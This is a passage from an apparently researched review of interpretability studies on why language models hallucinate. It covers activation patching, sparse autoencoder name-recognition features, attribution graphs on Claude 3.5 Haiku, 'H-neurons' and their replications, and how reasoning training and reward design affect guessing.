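| | Llama-2 | Pythia | GPT-J |
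|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Errors with too little subject information | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Errors of selection | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

These shares depend heavily on the cutoff. For Llama-2, a fact counted as retrieved if the right answer was among the top 320 tokens in at least one of 32 layers, which is a generous definition. But the logit lens is unreliable in early layers, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, so it may also miss facts that the model retrieved.

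The researchers then tested the two causes with a version of patching. Ordinary patching starts from a run with the right answer, which a hallucination doesn't provide. They therefore added random noise to the subject and kept the noise that moved the model towards the right answer. This gave them an erring run and a more truthful run of the same prompt. They exchanged single outputs of the feed-forward layers and attention heads between the two, and measured the change in

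log [P(wrong answer) / P(right answer)]

For errors with too little subject information, the most influential outputs came mostly from lower feed-forward layers at the subject's tokens. For selection errors, they came mostly from upper attention heads just before the answer.

This agrees with the sorting, but the experiment has some problems. The paper describes the exchange in two incompatible ways. Its procedure copies activity from the erring run into the truthful one, which tests whether a component can bring the error back. Its interpretation assumes that activity was copied in the other direction, which would test whether a component can remove the error. The stated cutoff for the noise would also admit runs in which the wrong answer was still up to 2.7 times as likely as the right one, though this may be a misprint.

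A run with a garbled subject is also an odd example of good recall. Noise might correct a selection error by weakening a misleading association, but it can't supply a fact about the subject that the model never retrieved. The results fit this interpretation, since the noise failed to correct 86% of the errors with too little subject information, compared with 45% of the selection errors.

In errors of selection, the subject is strongly associated with the right answer but even more strongly with the wrong one. These look much like what Cheang and colleagues call associated hallucinations, such as giving Chicago as Obama's birthplace. Yu and colleagues write that models are less certain when they lack information about the subject, but their figures show slightly less uncertainty in those cases (an average entropy of 4.54, against 4.76 for errors of selection).

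Finally, they fine-tuned the models with an extra objective that pushed the feed-forward layers towards the right answer and the attention heads away from the wrong one. Llama-2 then correctly answered 47.6% of reworded training questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, compared with 41.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. This is some evidence that these layers and heads matter. Showing that they matter more than others would require applying the same objective to different layers and comparing the results.

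### Splitting a hidden state into features

Patching a hidden state moves everything in it at once, so a successful patch doesn't show which piece of information made the difference. Sparse autoencoders are a way to separate the pieces. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each hidden state x as a sum of patterns from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Each d is a fixed pattern, called a feature, each a is the strength of that feature in this hidden state, and b is a constant. Training minimizes

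(reconstruction error)² + λ × (number of active features)

The second term keeps almost all the strengths at zero, so only a few features describe any one state. Researchers then read the passages where a feature is active and give it a label, such as "basketball". To test the label, they can use steering, which adds more of the feature to the hidden state by replacing x with x + αd, where α sets how much is added.

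Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for features that separate familiar from unfamiliar names. They asked Gemma 2 about thousands of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. For each feature, they calculated

separation = share of unknown names on which it is active − share of known names on which it is active

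and the reverse for features that respond to known names. They chose the features that worked best across all four types of name, and found them in the middle layers.

In the 2-billion-parameter model, the known-name feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-name feature is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". On ordinary web text, the features' activity had almost no correlation with how predictable the token was (0.067 at most), which is evidence against the simpler explanation that they respond to improbable wording.

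However, the features are far from perfect. When tested on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-name feature was active for 53% of titles in the smaller Gemma model, 55% in the larger one and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the titles may have resembled older text, but a mechanism that misses almost half of new songs, as in the Gemma models, could still allow many errors.

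### Steering a model to decline

Ferrando and colleagues next steered the chat version of Gemma 2, which Google had trained to decline some questions it can't answer. They used 100 questions about unknown names of each type. Adding the unknown-name feature made the 2-billion-parameter model decline nearly all of them. Removing that feature from everything the model writes to its residual stream greatly reduced the number it declined, and adding the known-name feature reduced it slightly.

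They found these features in the base model, before any chat training. This suggests that the model learns to recognize names during pretraining and that chat training then connects this ability to declining to answer.

Steering also changed how strongly the later heads attended to the name. Adding the unknown-name feature reduced this attention and adding the known-name feature increased it, as expected if recognition helps determine whether the model looks up facts. The researchers compared each effect with those of ten random features. The known-name feature raised attention significantly more than all ten did in both Gemma models and more than seven of the ten did in Llama 3.1 8B. The main unknown-name feature was less consistent, lowering attention more than nine or ten of the random features did in the smaller Gemma model and Llama, but more than only one did in the larger Gemma model.

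The effect on declining to answer also replicated only partly in Llama. Adding the unknown-name feature made Llama decline more, and removing it made Llama decline less, but adding the known-name feature didn't make it decline less. This failure matters because activating the known-name feature for an unfamiliar person is the intervention that most resembles a hallucination about that person.

### Attribution graphs

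Sparse autoencoders identify features but not how one feature affects another. Researchers at Anthropic developed attribution graphs to trace these connections. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method, which has four main steps:

1. Train a replacement for the model's feed-forward neurons. It reproduces their output using features that are easier to label, and only a few of these are active at a time.
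2. Run the original model on one prompt. Keep its attention patterns fixed, and add a correction wherever the replacement's output differs from the original's.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one.
4. Remove the features and connections that barely affect the answer, and group similar features together.

With attention fixed, the contributions simply add up:

contribution = activity of the earlier feature × weight of the connection

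A feature becomes active if its total input exceeds a threshold. A negative weight means that one feature suppresses another.

The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so researchers test it by changing the same features in that model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin", and the graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

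### A familiar name without an answer

Lindsey and colleagues used the same approach to study why Haiku answers some questions and declines others. Their central finding is that Haiku declines by default. When a prompt is formatted as a conversation with an assistant, "can't answer" features activate regardless of the question. Features for familiar names and known answers can suppress these "can't answer" features.

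Suppose, using invented numbers, that the "can't answer" features activate only when their total input is above 1, and that the conversation format always contributes 6.

- Michael Batkin is an unfamiliar name, so nothing opposes the default. The total is 6, and the model declines to name his sport.
- Michael Jordan strongly activates the known-answer features, which contribute −8. The total is −2, so the model answers "Basketball".
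- Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, activates them less strongly, and they contribute −6. The total is 0, so the model goes ahead and names a paper by him, though it doesn't have the right answer.

In the real experiment, Haiku credited Karpathy with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's own authors, it declined. The researchers then changed the known-answer features in all four cases:

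| Question | Usual response | Change to known-answer features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's sport | Basketball | Suppressed | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Batkin's sport | Declines | Activated | A seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| A paper by Batson | Declines | Activated | A hallucinated answer |
| A paper by Karpathy | A paper he didn't write | Suppressed | Declines, if the suppression is strong enough |

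The Karpathy result is the most useful for explaining hallucinations, because the researchers didn't induce the error, and they prevented it by changing one group of features. The activity of these features was therefore a source of the error, by the practical definition used so far. It was probably not the only source, since recalling one of Karpathy's real papers would also have prevented the error. It also doesn't explain why the model chose that particular paper. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a famous deep-learning paper was a plausible guess once the model was committed to answering.

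Haiku may have learned about a paper by Karpathy and failed to recall it. Calderon and colleagues found that models often fail to recall facts they have stored, and the Karpathy experiment didn't test for stored knowledge.

Activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, although the comparable intervention in Gemma 2 2B made it decline a question about a well-known basketball player. The interventions also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism.

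There is also little basis for estimating how common this kind of misfire is, because the Karpathy example is the only natural hallucination the researchers trace in detail, and they chose their examples from cases where the method worked. They report that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Errors when the prompt contains the facts

Recognizing a name matters less when the user supplies the needed facts. *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies models that receive facts from a table or a knowledge graph (a network of facts such as "Oasis, first gig, Boardwalk club"). Models take in text as a sequence, so the table or graph has to be written out as a long string first, and its layout can then give misleading cues.

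Li and colleagues found that when the model hallucinated, its attention was concentrated on structural cues that work as shortcuts instead of being spread over all the supplied facts. Its feed-forward layers also failed to build those facts into their representations, and the model relied on what it had learned in training.

The feed-forward pattern accompanied hallucinations consistently, while the attention pattern varied more from task to task. Both patterns also appeared in tables and in questions that require several steps through a graph, and the researchers could use them to detect hallucinations. This predictive evidence makes the feed-forward layers a good place to look for a cause, but the failure to use the supplied facts could begin earlier, for example if attention never moved the right fact to where the model needed it.

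As with attestation bias, the model relies too much on memory, using remembered text instead of the text in the prompt. The feed-forward layers play almost the opposite role here from the one in Yu and colleagues' study, where they supplied too little from memory. The two findings are compatible because Yu and colleagues' prompts contained no facts that the model could have used instead of memory.

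### Drift across layers

In *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) describe how an error develops from layer to layer, whereas the accounts so far identify a component or a group of features. They claim that the hidden state starts close to concepts that fit the prompt, then drifts towards others that often appeared with the prompt's words in training.

One method uses the logit lens to list the concepts closest to each layer's hidden state at the position where the model is about to answer. In one example, the prompt mentioned a bank and a river, but the very small model Qwen3-0.6B gave an answer about finance. At layer 15, the closest concepts included "river" and "water". At layers 23 and 27, they were mostly "money" and "finance".

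To measure the drift, Bhatia and colleagues divide the listed concepts into those that fit the context and those that fit the competing meaning, and calculate

alignment score = alignment with fitting concepts / alignment with all listed concepts

where alignment is the cosine between the hidden state and the concept's own list of numbers, with any minus sign removed. If the river concepts have alignments of 0.3 and 0.2 and the finance concepts 0.4 and 0.1, the score is 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.5. Across the test examples, the score in the last layer had a correlation of −0.863 with the error rate.

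This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model's output comes directly from comparing its last hidden state with every token's list of numbers. A score built from the same comparison should predict the output whatever caused the error. Scores from earlier layers would be better evidence of drift. But even for those layers, the researchers say that a competing meaning has substantially taken over once the score falls below 0.8, although at just under 0.8 most of the alignment is still with the right meaning.

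The method also draws arrows between concepts. To find how much "forest" supports "tree", for example, it replaces the word in the prompt that most activates "forest" and measures the fall in the probability of "tree". This intervention shows that the answer depends on a word in the prompt, but it does not show that one internal concept acts on another. The drift also does not show that co-occurrence in the training text caused it, because establishing that would require counts from the text.

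Bhatia and colleagues also compared their explanations with those from nine other methods. Theirs scored highest, at 0.71 out of 1, and causal tracing, a form of activation patching, came second at 0.59. But a language model assigned these scores using only the prompt, the answer, the right answer and the explanation. It had no access to the internal activity that the explanation was supposed to describe, so it could assess whether an explanation was plausible but couldn't check whether it was true.

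Suppose a model is told that someone in a forest sees a trunk, and it answers that the trunk is a car part. Any explanation that mentions the forest and the two meanings of "trunk" will seem reasonable, even if the method behind it found nothing in the model. Five judge models agreed closely with one another, and a small, informal human check gave similar scores, but the judge models and the people could all have favored explanations that only seemed reasonable. The main comparison also used models with only 135 million to 1 billion parameters.

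### Could all of these accounts be true?

The accounts mostly explain different things, so several can apply to the same error. Yu and colleagues try to explain why a model doesn't produce the right answer. They count anything but the right answer as a hallucination, so their test can't show why a model answered instead of declining. Lindsey and colleagues explain why the model answered, at least in one case. When Haiku named the wrong paper, it may have retrieved too little about Karpathy's work and also treated his name as familiar enough to answer.

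Other errors probably involve only some of these failures. A model can fall back on memory despite a table in the prompt without misjudging a name. A knowledge-deployment failure, such as choosing Einstein over Witten, looks more like wrong selection, although the answers alone can't confirm that.

The categories may also overlap inside the model. In Gemma 2, the unknown-name feature reduces attention to the name. If it activated for a name the model knows, the model could have the right fact available at the name's last token and still not copy it to the end of the prompt. Yu and colleagues' method would class this as a selection error, even though it would stem from a failure to recognize the name.

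Drift is the least specific of these accounts. A hidden state could move from a right answer towards a wrong one both when a model selects the wrong fact and when it ignores a table, so observing the drift wouldn't distinguish the two errors. A better test would apply patching, steering and attribution graphs to the same errors in the same model and check whether the methods agree on the cause.

### What the interventions can miss

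Most of the evidence comes from short questions built from templates. Yu and colleagues studied the first word of an answer, Ferrando and colleagues asked for simple facts about four types of name, and Lindsey and colleagues often asked for a one-word reply. None of these experiments covers errors that start earlier in a long answer. The model takes its own earlier sentences as input, so something it wrote several paragraphs before can cause a later error.

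Attribution graphs also have gaps. In a test on a small 18-layer model, the largest replacement model chose the same next token as the original for only 50% of the prompts. The prompts were harder than average because the researchers left out tokens that the original predicted with high confidence. Corrections added for each prompt make the outputs match exactly, but these corrections have no labels, and the two models may still produce the same output through different mechanisms.

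Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, which is a more serious problem for explaining hallucinations. A graph can show what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended to the first token. This matters because Yu and colleagues and Li and colleagues both attribute some errors to attention, and Ferrando and colleagues found that recognition features influence attention.

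Steering can also put a model into a state it would never reach on its own. Ferrando and colleagues made Gemma 2 2B decline to answer by using strengths of 400 to 550, about twice the size of the whole hidden state. Their comparison with random features helps show that size alone didn't produce the effect, but the responses could still be erratic. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model invented an answer (Berlin), and the steered model declined at strengths of 200 to 400. At 500 it called him a professional soccer player, although the dataset lists basketball players. A strong intervention can therefore show what a feature is able to do, but not how much it contributes in ordinary use.

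Finally, one component can make up for the loss of another, which hides the other's role. Lindsey and colleagues found that two paths led Haiku to "basketball", one specific to Michael Jordan and one that promotes sports in general. Almost every prompt they examined had several such paths. Suppose either of two components is enough to keep the probability of an answer at 0.80, and the probability falls to 0.10 only when both are removed. Removing them one at a time would change nothing, so both would appear irrelevant.

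Researchers can find such backups by testing components in combination, as Yavuz did with small groups of neurons. But the replacement model for Haiku has 30 million features, which form about 450 trillion pairs, so they can't test every combination.

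## Can hallucination be traced to a few neurons?

One way to narrow the search is to train a classifier to pick out a few promising components and then intervene on those. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with the feed-forward neurons of six open models. They concluded that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons can reliably predict whether its answer is a hallucination, that these "H-neurons" make the model too willing to go along with the user, and that they form during pretraining.

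The name suggests that hallucination has a unique location inside the model, which neither good predictions nor a successful intervention would establish.

### How the neurons were chosen

Gao and colleagues asked each model questions from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, ten times each. They kept 1,000 questions that the model got right every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time without declining to answer. They then measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output at each token:

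CETT = ‖the neuron's output‖ / ‖the whole layer's output‖

The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. If the layer's output were a list of only two numbers, (3, 4), its length would be 5, and a neuron that contributed (3, 0) would have a CETT of 3/5, or 0.6. Real layers have 10,000 neurons or more, so a typical value is tiny.

CETT is short for "cumulative errors of tail truncation". *ReLU² Wins* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to measure how much of a layer's output is lost when the weakest neurons are skipped to save time. Gao and colleagues apply it to one neuron at a time and call it a measure of "causal efficacy". That seems too strong, because CETT measures the size of a neuron's contribution but not whether that contribution made the wrong answer more likely.

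For each response, the researchers averaged every neuron's CETT over the tokens that state the answer, and separately over the remaining tokens. They labeled the averages from the answer tokens of wrong responses as 1 and everything else as 0, so that the classifier would ignore neurons that are active for any factual claim. The classifier is a probe like those described earlier, trained to minimize

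loss = −Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ Σ |w_j|

Here y is the label, p is the predicted probability of a hallucination, and w_j is the weight on neuron j. The first sum is small when the predictions are good. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the size of the weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. A larger λ leaves fewer neurons with nonzero weights.

The neurons with positive weights are the H-neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 feed-forward neurons, and the method selected roughly nine of them.

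As with other probes, the right and wrong answers in the training data come from different questions, so the method could select neurons that only respond to obscure subjects.

### Detection in six models

The table shows how often the classifiers could tell hallucinations from correct responses. In each cell, the first figure is for a classifier trained on H-neurons and the second is for one trained on the same number of random neurons. Guessing would score about 50%.

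| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ (biomedical) | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4% / 61.7% | 75.5% / 59.4% | 91.1% / 80.9% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 81.0% / 61.1% | 69.5% / 52.8% | 86.6% / 57.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9% / 62.0% | 71.0% / 56.0% | 71.9% / 56.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6% / 65.2% | 72.0% / 61.8% | 95.9% / 58.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% / 56.1% | 66.0% / 52.9% | 43.1% / 50.6% |
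| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% / 68.4% | 74.3% / 66.9% | 96.7% / 69.6% |

The classifiers were trained only on TriviaQA, so the results on biomedical questions are evidence that they learned something more general. The last column comes from questions about things that don't exist, such as a medicine with a made-up name. H-neurons did very well on these questions in four models, but in Llama-3.1-8B they scored worse than both random neurons and guessing.

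A handful of random neurons is also an easy baseline to beat, because the H-neurons are the best of several hundred thousand. Larger random groups do much better. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) trained probes on four models' answers to medical questions, using neurons from one layer at a time. Selected neurons had a clear advantage only in groups of fewer than about 50, and random groups of about 300 did as well as selected ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, 500 random neurons from a layer of 14,336 reached an AUROC of 0.859, compared with 0.863 for the best probe. So a few well-chosen neurons may be enough to detect many hallucinations, but other neurons also carry the information.

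### The over-compliance claim

Gao and colleagues next multiplied the activity of the H-neurons by a factor between 0 and 3 while the model answered. A factor of 0 switches the neurons off, 1 leaves them unchanged and 3 triples their activity.

They suspected that a model invents answers because it is over-compliant, meaning that it tries to satisfy the request at the expense of truth or safety. If so, scaling the neurons should also change how the model behaves in other situations. They tested four:

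- The question has a false premise, such as one about the feathers of a cat.
- The prompt contains a passage with false information, such as an invented claim about Marie Curie.
- The user says that a correct answer is wrong.
- The user asks for something harmful.

Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor. The average increase per unit was about 3.0 percentage points in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones, or roughly 9 and 7 points over the full range. The rise wasn't always steady. When users challenged Gemma-3-4B's correct answers, for example, its compliance rose at first and then fell.

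Gao and colleagues report no comparison with random neurons, so any disturbance to the model could have caused the effect. An independent replication on Gemma-3-4B, published on a personal website, includes this comparison. In *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons*, Nguyen selected 38 neurons that detected hallucinations with 76.5% accuracy, almost the same as the original figure. According to *Week 2*, a progress report from the project, the model accepted false information from a passage in 64.2% of cases with these neurons switched off and 70.5% with their activity tripled. With eight sets of random neurons instead, the rate stayed near 66%. The results for false premises were similar.

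This is good evidence that the selected neurons have a specific effect on compliance, at least in one small model. But the effect is narrow, since the outcome ever changed on only 138 of the 1,000 passage questions. The evidence from harmful requests is also weaker. The original test cut responses off after 256 tokens, and when Nguyen allowed full-length responses, the rise in compliance was no longer statistically significant.

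It is less clear that the experiment is about hallucination. The test with false passages comes from a benchmark that scores following the passage as correct, but Gao and colleagues count the same behavior as over-compliance. A model that follows the passage is faithful to it by the definition used earlier. None of the four tests measures how often the model gives false answers to ordinary trivia questions, even though the researchers used such questions to find the neurons.

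The scaling results don't establish that invented answers are a kind of compliance, but the idea is still plausible. It would fit the evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which could have declined to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy but instead named one he didn't write.

### Do the neurons form in pretraining?

Gao and colleagues used two tests to find out when the neurons acquire their role. They first applied the classifiers trained on the chat models, without retraining, to the base models those chat models were built from. The classifiers did better than chance for all six models on all three datasets, with AUROCs above 0.86 for both Mistral models on TriviaQA.

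They then measured how much fine-tuning had changed each neuron's weights, and ranked all the neurons from 0 (changed most) to 1 (changed least). If fine-tuning had changed H-neurons as much as other neurons, their average rank would be about 0.5. In Mistral-Small it was 0.97, so fine-tuning changed them less than almost all other neurons. They reported only that the averages for the Gemma and Llama models were above 0.58, so the tendency may be much weaker in those models.

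The first test is fairly convincing evidence that the predictive signal exists before fine-tuning. The result is consistent with McKenna and colleagues' finding of attestation bias in base models and Ferrando and colleagues' finding that base models already have features for familiar names.

Gao and colleagues scaled the neurons only in the chat models, so their results don't show that the neurons cause anything in the base models. Their weight comparison is also incomplete, because a neuron's activity depends on two sets of input weights and they compared only one of them, along with the output weights. Even a neuron whose own weights never changed could behave differently after fine-tuning if its inputs from earlier layers changed.

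### Why an L1 penalty can choose arbitrarily

Suppose two neurons, A and B, always have the same activity, and the classifier needs a total weight of 2 on that activity to make good predictions. It could put all the weight on A, all of it on B, or 1 on each. The L1 penalty is 2λ in every case, so the formula doesn't favor any of these choices.

Now suppose B's activity is always 1% lower than A's. Using B alone would require a weight of about 2.02, which carries a slightly larger penalty, so the classifier gives A all the weight and B none. The researchers would then report A as an H-neuron and leave out B, though B carries exactly the same information. With a slightly different sample of questions, noise could make the classifier choose B instead.

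An L2 penalty instead adds up the squares of the weights. Putting all the weight on one neuron gives a penalty of 2² + 0² = 4, while splitting it equally between two gives 1² + 1² = 2. An L2 penalty therefore tends to spread weight across correlated neurons, and few weights drop to zero.

Something like this seems to have happened in Nguyen's replication. One neuron looked like a possible hub for hallucination because its weight was 1.65 times that of the runner-up. But according to *Neuron 4288*, an appendix to the project, it fell to fifth place under a slightly looser penalty, and its AUROC on its own was only 0.590, compared with 0.703 for another neuron. The looser penalty also selected 219 neurons instead of 38 and detected hallucinations more accurately, so the size of the set depends heavily on a setting the researcher chooses.

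### A retest with five checks

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested the method for this problem. They used Gemma-3-4B and MedGemma-4B, a medical version of it, on TriviaQA, BioASQ and Natural Questions. They propose five checks for any claim that a behavior depends on a few neurons:

1. See whether the selected neurons are strongly correlated with neurons that the classifier left out.
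2. Repeat the selection on resampled data and measure how much the sets overlap.
3. Repeat it with an L2 penalty and see whether the same neurons come out on top.
4. Compare interventions on the selected neurons with interventions on random neurons from the same layers.
5. Compare the neurons selected on different datasets and in different models.

The detection result replicated. For Gemma-3-4B, the AUROC was 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on Natural Questions, and MedGemma's scores were slightly lower. Cavus and colleagues write that two of these results are higher than the original ones, but they compare AUROC with accuracy, so the figures don't show which study detected hallucinations better.

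The table gives Gemma-3-4B's results on the first three checks. The overlap is the number of neurons that two sets share, divided by the number that appear in either set. Two sets of nine neurons with six in common would have an overlap of 6/12, or 0.5.

| Dataset | Neurons selected | Strongly correlated with a neuron left out | Average overlap between repeat selections | Also top-ranked with an L2 penalty |
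|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| Natural Questions | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that wasn't selected. The repeat selections overlapped only moderately, and the L2 penalty mostly favored different neurons. These results are what one would expect if the L1 penalty were choosing representatives from groups of similar neurons. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that the cutoffs for passing each check are rules of thumb, but most of these results miss them by a wide margin.

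No neuron appeared in the sets for all three datasets. TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four, TriviaQA and Natural Questions shared one, and BioASQ and Natural Questions shared none. Four is still far more than expected by chance, since the model has 348,160 neurons. The classifiers also worked to some extent on each other's datasets, with AUROCs from 0.626 to 0.868, even when they had no neurons in common. The simplest explanation is that many neurons carry related information and each classifier uses a few of them.

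The signal may not extend much beyond factual questions. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested five models on six kinds of task, including legal questions, moral judgments and finding flaws in code. Classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.783 on the task they were trained on but 0.563 on a different one. Some of the errors they were meant to predict, such as misjudging the tone of a sentence about finance, are hardly hallucinations in the usual sense, so it isn't surprising that different neurons predict them.

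Both models in the retest are small and closely related, so other families might give more stable selections. Cavus and colleagues describe their labels as stricter than those in the original study, but both studies required ten right or ten wrong answers out of ten. More importantly, the retest counted refusals as wrong answers, whereas Gao and colleagues excluded them. Some of the neurons in the retest may therefore detect refusals rather than hallucinations.

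### Does switching the neurons off reduce errors?

If H-neurons cause false answers, switching them off should make a model more accurate, or at least no less accurate. Cavus and colleagues measured this on 500 questions for each model:

| Model and dataset | Unchanged | H-neurons off | H-neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
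| MedGemma-4B, BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Accuracy fell in both models when the H-neurons were off. It also fell when their activity doubled, so there is no sign that answers shift steadily from true to false as the neurons become more active.

Cavus and colleagues interpret the drop as confirming the original causal claim, because it is statistically significant and they say that random neurons don't reproduce it. But on TriviaQA the random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, more than half of the 2.4-point drop from the H-neurons. The significance test compared the H-neurons with the unchanged model, not with the random neurons. The contrast is clearer on BioASQ, where accuracy rose slightly with random neurons.

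The drop could still fit the over-compliance theory. A less compliant model might decline more questions, including some it would have answered correctly, and the scoring would count each refusal as an error. But the drop could also mean that the intervention did some general damage, and Cavus and colleagues didn't test the models' other abilities.

Two other studies found that intervening on selected neurons had almost no effect on factual errors. When Vaddi and Vaddi switched off the selected neurons in three models, the hallucination rate changed by about 0.2 percentage points, and tripling the neurons' activity had no larger effect. Vankadaru and colleagues compared selected neurons with random ones in 16 combinations of model and dataset, and found no significant advantage for the selected neurons in any combination. Several of those comparisons included too few errors to reveal a small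 effect, and the interventions covered only one layer.

The most positive result concerns fabricated citations. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) searched Qwen2.5-32B for neurons linked to errors in each part of a reference, such as the title or the authors. To deal with correlated neurons, they combined L1 and L2 penalties and kept only the neurons that appeared in more than 60% of 20 repeated rounds of selection.

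Switching off the 224 title neurons raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%, and switching off the 78 author neurons raised the share of correct author lists from 17.5% to 23.7%. The same approach left accuracy almost unchanged for document identifiers and lowered it for years and venues. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so the gain in titles amounts to six or seven more correct titles.

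Switching off random neurons as a control cut title accuracy to 59.9%. This is puzzling because random neurons did far less damage in the other experiments, and it makes the selected neurons look better by comparison. Quadrupling the activity of the title neurons reduced title accuracy to 4.7%, but the study didn't run a matching test with random neurons, so much of that drop could be general damage to the model.

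The evidence still supports part of the original claim. The H-neurons carry a signal that predicts hallucinations on factual questions, and they have some causal influence, which is clearer for compliance than for factual accuracy. The evidence doesn't support a unique location. Cavus and colleagues suggest testing this more directly by intervening on neurons that are strongly correlated with the H-neurons but that the classifier left out. They have not yet run this test. If the omitted neurons have the same effect, the H-neurons are only examples from a larger group.

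## Does training for reasoning make models hallucinate more?

The work on H-neurons suggests that some of the activity that predicts hallucination is already present after pretraining. Later training could still make hallucination more or less common, and reasoning models go through more of that training than other models.

Developers turn an ordinary language model into a reasoning model in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate written reasoning traces. If a stronger model wrote the traces, this is called distillation. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own traces and answers, a program checks the final answers, and training makes outputs with correct answers more likely. Many developers use both methods, in that order.

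### Why rewarding right answers favors guessing

Rewards in training can create the same incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues found in benchmarks. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing is better than saying "I don't know" whenever p is above zero. If a wrong answer loses a point and "I don't know" still earns zero, a guess earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, so guessing is better only when p is above one half.

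GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, has the model try each question several times and calculates an advantage for every attempt:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In an invented example, a model tries a question eight times. It gets the answer right once, gets it wrong four times, and says "I don't know" three times.

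| Attempt | Advantage if only right answers earn a point | Advantage if wrong answers also lose a point |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +2.65 | +1.98 |
| "I don't know" | −0.38 | +0.54 |
| Wrong | −0.38 | −0.90 |

The first rule discourages declining to answer exactly as much as it discourages a false answer. *TruthRL* (2025) uses this argument to support a reward with three values. But if all eight attempts at a question fail, the first rule gives each one an advantage of 0, so the question has no effect on training. The pressure to guess therefore comes from questions that the model sometimes gets right.

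### Comparing released models

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on TriviaQA and SimpleQA, a harder set of 4,326 short factual questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in nine of the comparisons, with the non-reasoning model first.

| Training | Reasoning model | Compared with | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
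|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Both methods | Qwen3-32B | The same model, thinking off | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| Both methods | GLM-4-Z1-32B | GLM-4-32B-Base | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | MiMo-7B-Base | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | DeepMath-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
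| Reinforcement learning only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Fine-tuning only | R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Fine-tuning only | R1-Distill-LLaMA-70B | LLaMA-3.3-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| Fine-tuning only | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-14B-Base | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

All four models trained with both methods beat their counterparts, while the others mostly did worse. Yao and colleagues conclude that combining the methods reduces hallucination and that using either alone increases it.

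They blame two behaviors. In "flaw repetition", a model keeps repeating the same faulty reasoning, sometimes until it runs out of space. In "think-answer mismatch", a model reaches one answer in its trace but gives another. For example, one model chose Freddie Keppard as the founder of a jazz group in its trace, then named Fred Hager in its answer. On SimpleQA, a judge model found repetition in 17.8% of DeepMath-Zero's errors and a mismatch in 4.6%, compared with 5.6% and 1.0% for GLM-4-Z1-32B. So even in DeepMath-Zero, more than three quarters of the errors showed neither behavior.

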